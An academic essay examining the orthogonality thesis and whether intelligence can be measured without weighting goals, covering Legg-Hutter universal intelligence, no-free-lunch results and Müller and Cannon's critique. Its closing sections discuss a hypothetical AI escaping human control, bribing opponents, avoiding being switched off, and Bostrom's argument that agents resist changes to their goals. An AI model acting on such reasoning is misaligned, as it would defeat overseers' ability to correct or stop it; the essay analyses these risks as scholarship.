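The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not tasks such as folding proteins or forecasting hurricanes. A single final goal can require many skills, as turning the planet into paperclips would. Different final goals can also require the same skill. The ability to design a protein that binds to a chosen target is useful for making both medicines and poisons. An agent with only one final goal may therefore need to be as general as any scientist, and if generality requires a lot of resources, it will require them whether the goal is to make paperclips or to cure malaria.

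The computation required would count against strong orthogonality only if it were greater for agents with certain goals, by more than the difficulty of those goals explains. Millidge's account suggests that learned policies save the most computation when similar situations keep coming up and the agent quickly finds out how well it did. These conditions hold for making paperclips but not for preventing a disaster that happens once a century. However, someone trying to prevent the disaster only for pay would have the same trouble, so the difficulty comes from the goal itself.

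Expense could still affect which agents people build. Goldfeder and colleagues expect systems that cost too much or are too unreliable to lose out to systems better suited to the work people want done. This competition favours systems that are good at profitable tasks, and it might make paperclip maximizers rare. It wouldn't by itself favour systems with good final goals, because a system can do profitable work as a means to some other goal, just as the people in Yudkowsky's story make paperclips for money.

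## Whether intelligence can be measured without choosing a range of goals

The orthogonality thesis seems to need a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on choosing which goals count, because Bostrom's phrase "any level of intelligence" presupposes that agents have levels. A company that compares AI systems by how well they do profitable work, for example, has already made such a choice. But if every goal counts equally, the no-free-lunch theorem puts all black-box search methods on the same level. A critic can therefore drop the four premises and argue that nobody can rank agents by intelligence without first deciding that some goals count more than others. The earlier replies don't answer this argument, because they reject the uniform average without offering a replacement.

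### Two agents and four goals

Suppose an examiner sets two agents the same four goals and lets them try each one ten times.

| Goal set by the examiner | Agent A's successes | Agent B's successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grow a field of wheat | 9 | 4 |
| Repair a pump | 8 | 3 |
| Factor a large number | 2 | 6 |
| Win a game of chess | 1 | 7 |

If the goals count equally, both agents average five successes. If the examiner gives wheat 40 percent of the weight, pumps 30, factoring 20 and chess 10, A scores 6.5 and B scores 4.4. Assigning the same weights in the opposite order puts B ahead, 5.6 to 3.5, although neither agent has changed.

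Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. An agent that succeeded at every attempt would beat both A and B however the examiner weighted the goals. We could therefore rank agents without weights by calling one agent more intelligent than another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on some.

One agent can be ranked above another without weighting goals if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. This test can work for a short list of goals, but not for every possible situation. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no agent passes it against any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, then for each of them there is an environment that leads both to the point where they first choose differently, then rewards that agent forever and the other never. Ranking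 agents across all computable environments therefore requires deciding how much weight to give each environment.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a single set of weights for everything. Their informal definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and numerical rewards. The intelligence of an agent π is

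Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so simpler environments get more weight, as in the universal distribution.

Legg and Hutter treat rewards as part of the environment. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. A game that used the same coins but rewarded wrong guesses would be a different environment, with a different best policy. Υ therefore averages over goals as well as worlds. In the earlier notation f(x) = u(w(x)), each environment contains both a world w and a goal u, and K measures the complexity of the two together.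 Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a separate goal system would be more accurate, but they include it in the environment for simplicity.

Legg and Hutter argue that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments uniformly. The weights couldn't be uniform, since there are infinitely many environments. They leave open whether a more general theorem limits how well computable agents can score, but they knew of none.

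Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. They want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring the simpler explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, points out that the razor applies to answers, whereas the environments in the formula are questions. Environments that take longer programs to describe are harder questions, so one could argue that they deserve more weight.

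Under these weights, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, below a program that just keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for processing human senses. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with programs of at most 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

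### What happens with equal weights

Equal weights are possible if the number of environments is finite. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves a no-free-lunch result for this case. Each environment is a machine with a fixed number of states. The agent's action and the machine's current state determine the next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard assumes that a machine never returns to an earlier state and that all machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 1/2.

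Suppose one machine gives a reward of 0 when the agent performs a certain action in a certain state, and another machine is identical except that it gives a reward of 1 at that point. The agent can't tell the two apart before it gets there, and it never returns to use what it has learned. The two machines have equal weight, so the agent gets each reward equally often.

This result goes further than the 1997 theorem because its agents receive observations as well as scores and act in a world that changes as they act. Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition that states never repeat, because of the second law of thermodynamics. The equal weighting, however, is unrealistic, and it makes the past useless as a guide to the future. In a shorter version from 2009, Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the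 past. He suggests writing the environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, which would favour worlds where similar situations tend to turn out similarly.

### The choice of programming language

Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but even a small constant can matter in Υ, because ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

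Hibbard shows that for any environment μ and any positive margin ε, there is a universal language in which every agent's score lies between V(π, μ)/2 and V(π, μ)/2 + ε. In this language, the one-digit program "1" produces μ, which gives μ half of all the possible weight, and every other working program starts with a long string of zeros. With eight zeros, all the other environments together add less than 0.01 to an agent's score. If μ is chess, an agent whose expected reward at chess is 0.02 higher than another's then gets the higher overall score, even if it can do nothing else, so Deep Blue would rank near the top.

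Leike and Hutter apply similar constructions to AIXI, which gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same language. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. They prove three results, each for any margin ε above 0:

- Whatever language the measure uses, some other language produces an AIXI that scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- Whatever language AIXI uses, there is a measure on which it scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
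- For any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a measure on which it scores within ε of the best possible.

The second result can be proved by assigning nearly all the weight to an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever if it is any other. AIXI then loses almost all the available reward with its first action.

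The first result holds because a badly chosen language can make AIXI assign a high probability to disaster if it departs from some routine. It then never departs, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the prediction. A bad choice does less harm to a pure predictor, because changing the language adds only a limited number of mistakes.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They also call some of the languages they construct unnatural, and most people would agree that an exam decided by the first move is a bad exam. But there is no accepted definition of a natural language for this purpose. One proposal is to require short translation programs between the chosen language and a reference language, but then someone must still choose the reference language. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*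 constructs an even more extreme case, in which a single environment determines the scores of certain agents because the contributions of all other environments cancel out.

### Agents that want something other than the reward

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose restricting the language to a symmetric one, in which each environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that an environment can also punish. An environment's mirror image reverses the sign of every reward. Every agent also has a mirror image, which behaves as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa.

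"Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence" (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proves two results about intelligence scores based on a symmetric programming language, meaning one in which reversing an environment's rewards doesn't change the length of its shortest program. If an agent has score s, its mirror image, which acts as the agent would if the rewards were reversed, has score −s. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so its score must be 0. These results can fail in other languages, but under mild technical conditions any universal language can be made symmetric by starting each program with the word POS or NEG, where NEG reverses the rewards. This method also works on a language chosen to give chess extra weight, so symmetry doesn't determine how much each environment counts towards the score.

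An agent that wants only paperclips, plans brilliantly and ignores the reward signal would score 0, the same as an agent that repeats a single action forever. If intelligence were defined as Υ, this would be a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis that does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorem. Υ counts only the reward an agent obtains, so it can measure the paperclip agent's skill only if the agent has some reason to want the reward.

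Alexander and Hutter consider taking the absolute value of the score, which they say would fit Bostrom's thesis better. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test must know the answers, and an agent that reliably collects punishments might likewise be intelligent and want them. They treat the score and its absolute value as equally valid measures of different things. But the paperclip agent's score would still be 0. It would be better to reward the agent with something it wants, such as wire.

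### Measures that name their range

Other researchers accept that a measure needs a range and state the one they use. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills "over a scope of tasks", taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalize. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they didn't know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent. This separates intelligence from skill that comes from unlimited practice. Chollet recommends comparing general AI with humans, with both starting from similar built-in knowledge.

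Under this definition, the order of A and B could still flip if the scope changed from farm work to board games. Goldfeder and colleagues object that Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction. This objection concerns the word "general" and doesn't affect a measure that states its scope. They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition, arguing that no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. But an agent can get a Υ score without doing well in all of them, and the most complex environments have almost no weight.

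Recent work makes the dependence explicit in the notation. *The Relativity of AGI* defines the generality of an agent A with a budget B as

G(A; B) = E[Π(τ, A; B)],

where Π is the agent's performance on a task τ and E is the average over a chosen distribution of tasks. Each task consists of an environment and a separate utility function, which scores the results. Unlike Υ, this lets an examiner keep the world fixed and vary only the goal. The paper also defines a version that focuses on an agent's worst results. By that standard, B could beat A in the table even with equal weights, since B's lowest result is three successes out of ten and A's is one.

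All of this supports the critic's main point that there is no neutral measure of intelligence. Anyone who wants to rank all agents has to choose a range of goals.

### Goals on the exam and goals of the agent

The table doesn't show what A and B ultimately want. B might play chess because it values winning for its own sake, or because the examiner pays it. The weights apply to goals that the examiner sets, while the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, which an agent already has when it takes the exam.

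Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skills such as prediction and planning. An examiner could test these skills by asking an agent to predict how much steel a mill will produce next month, or to find the cheapest way to move ten tons of wire across a city, and then checking the answers against what happens. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants to cure malaria can take the same test, and the examiner doesn't need to know which is which. But both agents need a reason to try, since either might fail on purpose.

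The examiner still has to choose the questions. Different agents will do well on an exam about steel than on one about parasites, and by the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, no method predicts best when every possible world counts equally. Bostrom's definition therefore still requires a range, but the range consists of facts and assigned tasks. With the reversed weights in the table, B scores 5.6, and the thesis is then that other possible agents with more or less any final goal could also score 5.6. Different weights give B a different score, and the thesis applies to that score in the same way.

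The orthogonality thesis is therefore incomplete until someone specifies a measure of intelligence, but that doesn't make it false. To refute it by choice of measure, a critic would need a reasonable measure on which only agents with certain final goals could score highly. It is easy to invent an unreasonable one, such as an exam that gives most of its marks for valuing honesty for its own sake.

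Bostrom's definition of intelligence excludes such exams. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says such an agent could still be excellent at planning and therefore very intelligent.

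### How much agreement the thesis needs

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) argues that the idea of an optimal intelligence algorithm is meaningless unless different forms of intelligence can be compared. A defender of orthogonality doesn't need an optimal algorithm or a complete ranking. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes Bostrom's later definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The words "of interest" limit this to a range of domains, though a broad one. If a system is far better than people at engineering, forecasting, persuasion and research, the weight given to each makes little difference to the comparison.

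Fine comparisons of intelligence are difficult. If a paperclip maximizer is better at metallurgy and a malaria researcher is better at biology, there may be no answer to whether they are equally intelligent. Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as two axes suggests more precision than anyone can achieve, and "any level of intelligence" is best read as any broad band, such as far below human, roughly human or far above human. Arguments about AI risk require only the highest band.

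### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. General intelligence, which humans have, includes the ability to reconsider the goal itself. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they think a superintelligent AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that an agent with general intelligence could reject a bad goal. If so, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control can't be combined into a valid argument.

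They illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game. It might realize that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that can think of this couldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

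This objection differs from the one about measurement. Müller and Cannon don't use "general" to mean successful on average over all goals, so their argument doesn't depend on how anyone weights the goals. An agent could score perfectly on every test of prediction and planning without ever questioning its final goal. Their distinction affects the reply based on Bostrom's definition, because that reply restricts intelligence to instrumental skill. The restricted thesis supports the argument for AI risk only if instrumental skill is enough to make an agent dangerous.

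It is probably enough, because the bribe and the off switch both affect whether the program wins. A good planner with broad knowledge of the world could therefore think of them without asking whether winning is worthwhile. To conclude that something else matters more, the planner would need a standard other than winning. It could understand what people mean by such a standard, and predict what they would say about it, without adopting it. Müller and Cannon discuss this possibility and reply that someone would have to show that moral insight is possible without moral motivation.

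Their evidence is that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revisions. This shows that some intelligent agents do this, but the orthogonality thesis fails only if all sufficiently intelligent agents must do it. Bostrom gives a reason to expect that many won't, which is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it usually has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them.

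A critic can still insist that "intelligence" should include a readiness to give up bad goals. The orthogonality thesis would then be false by definition, but a skilled planner with a bad goal would be no safer. Müller and Cannon themselves warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly.
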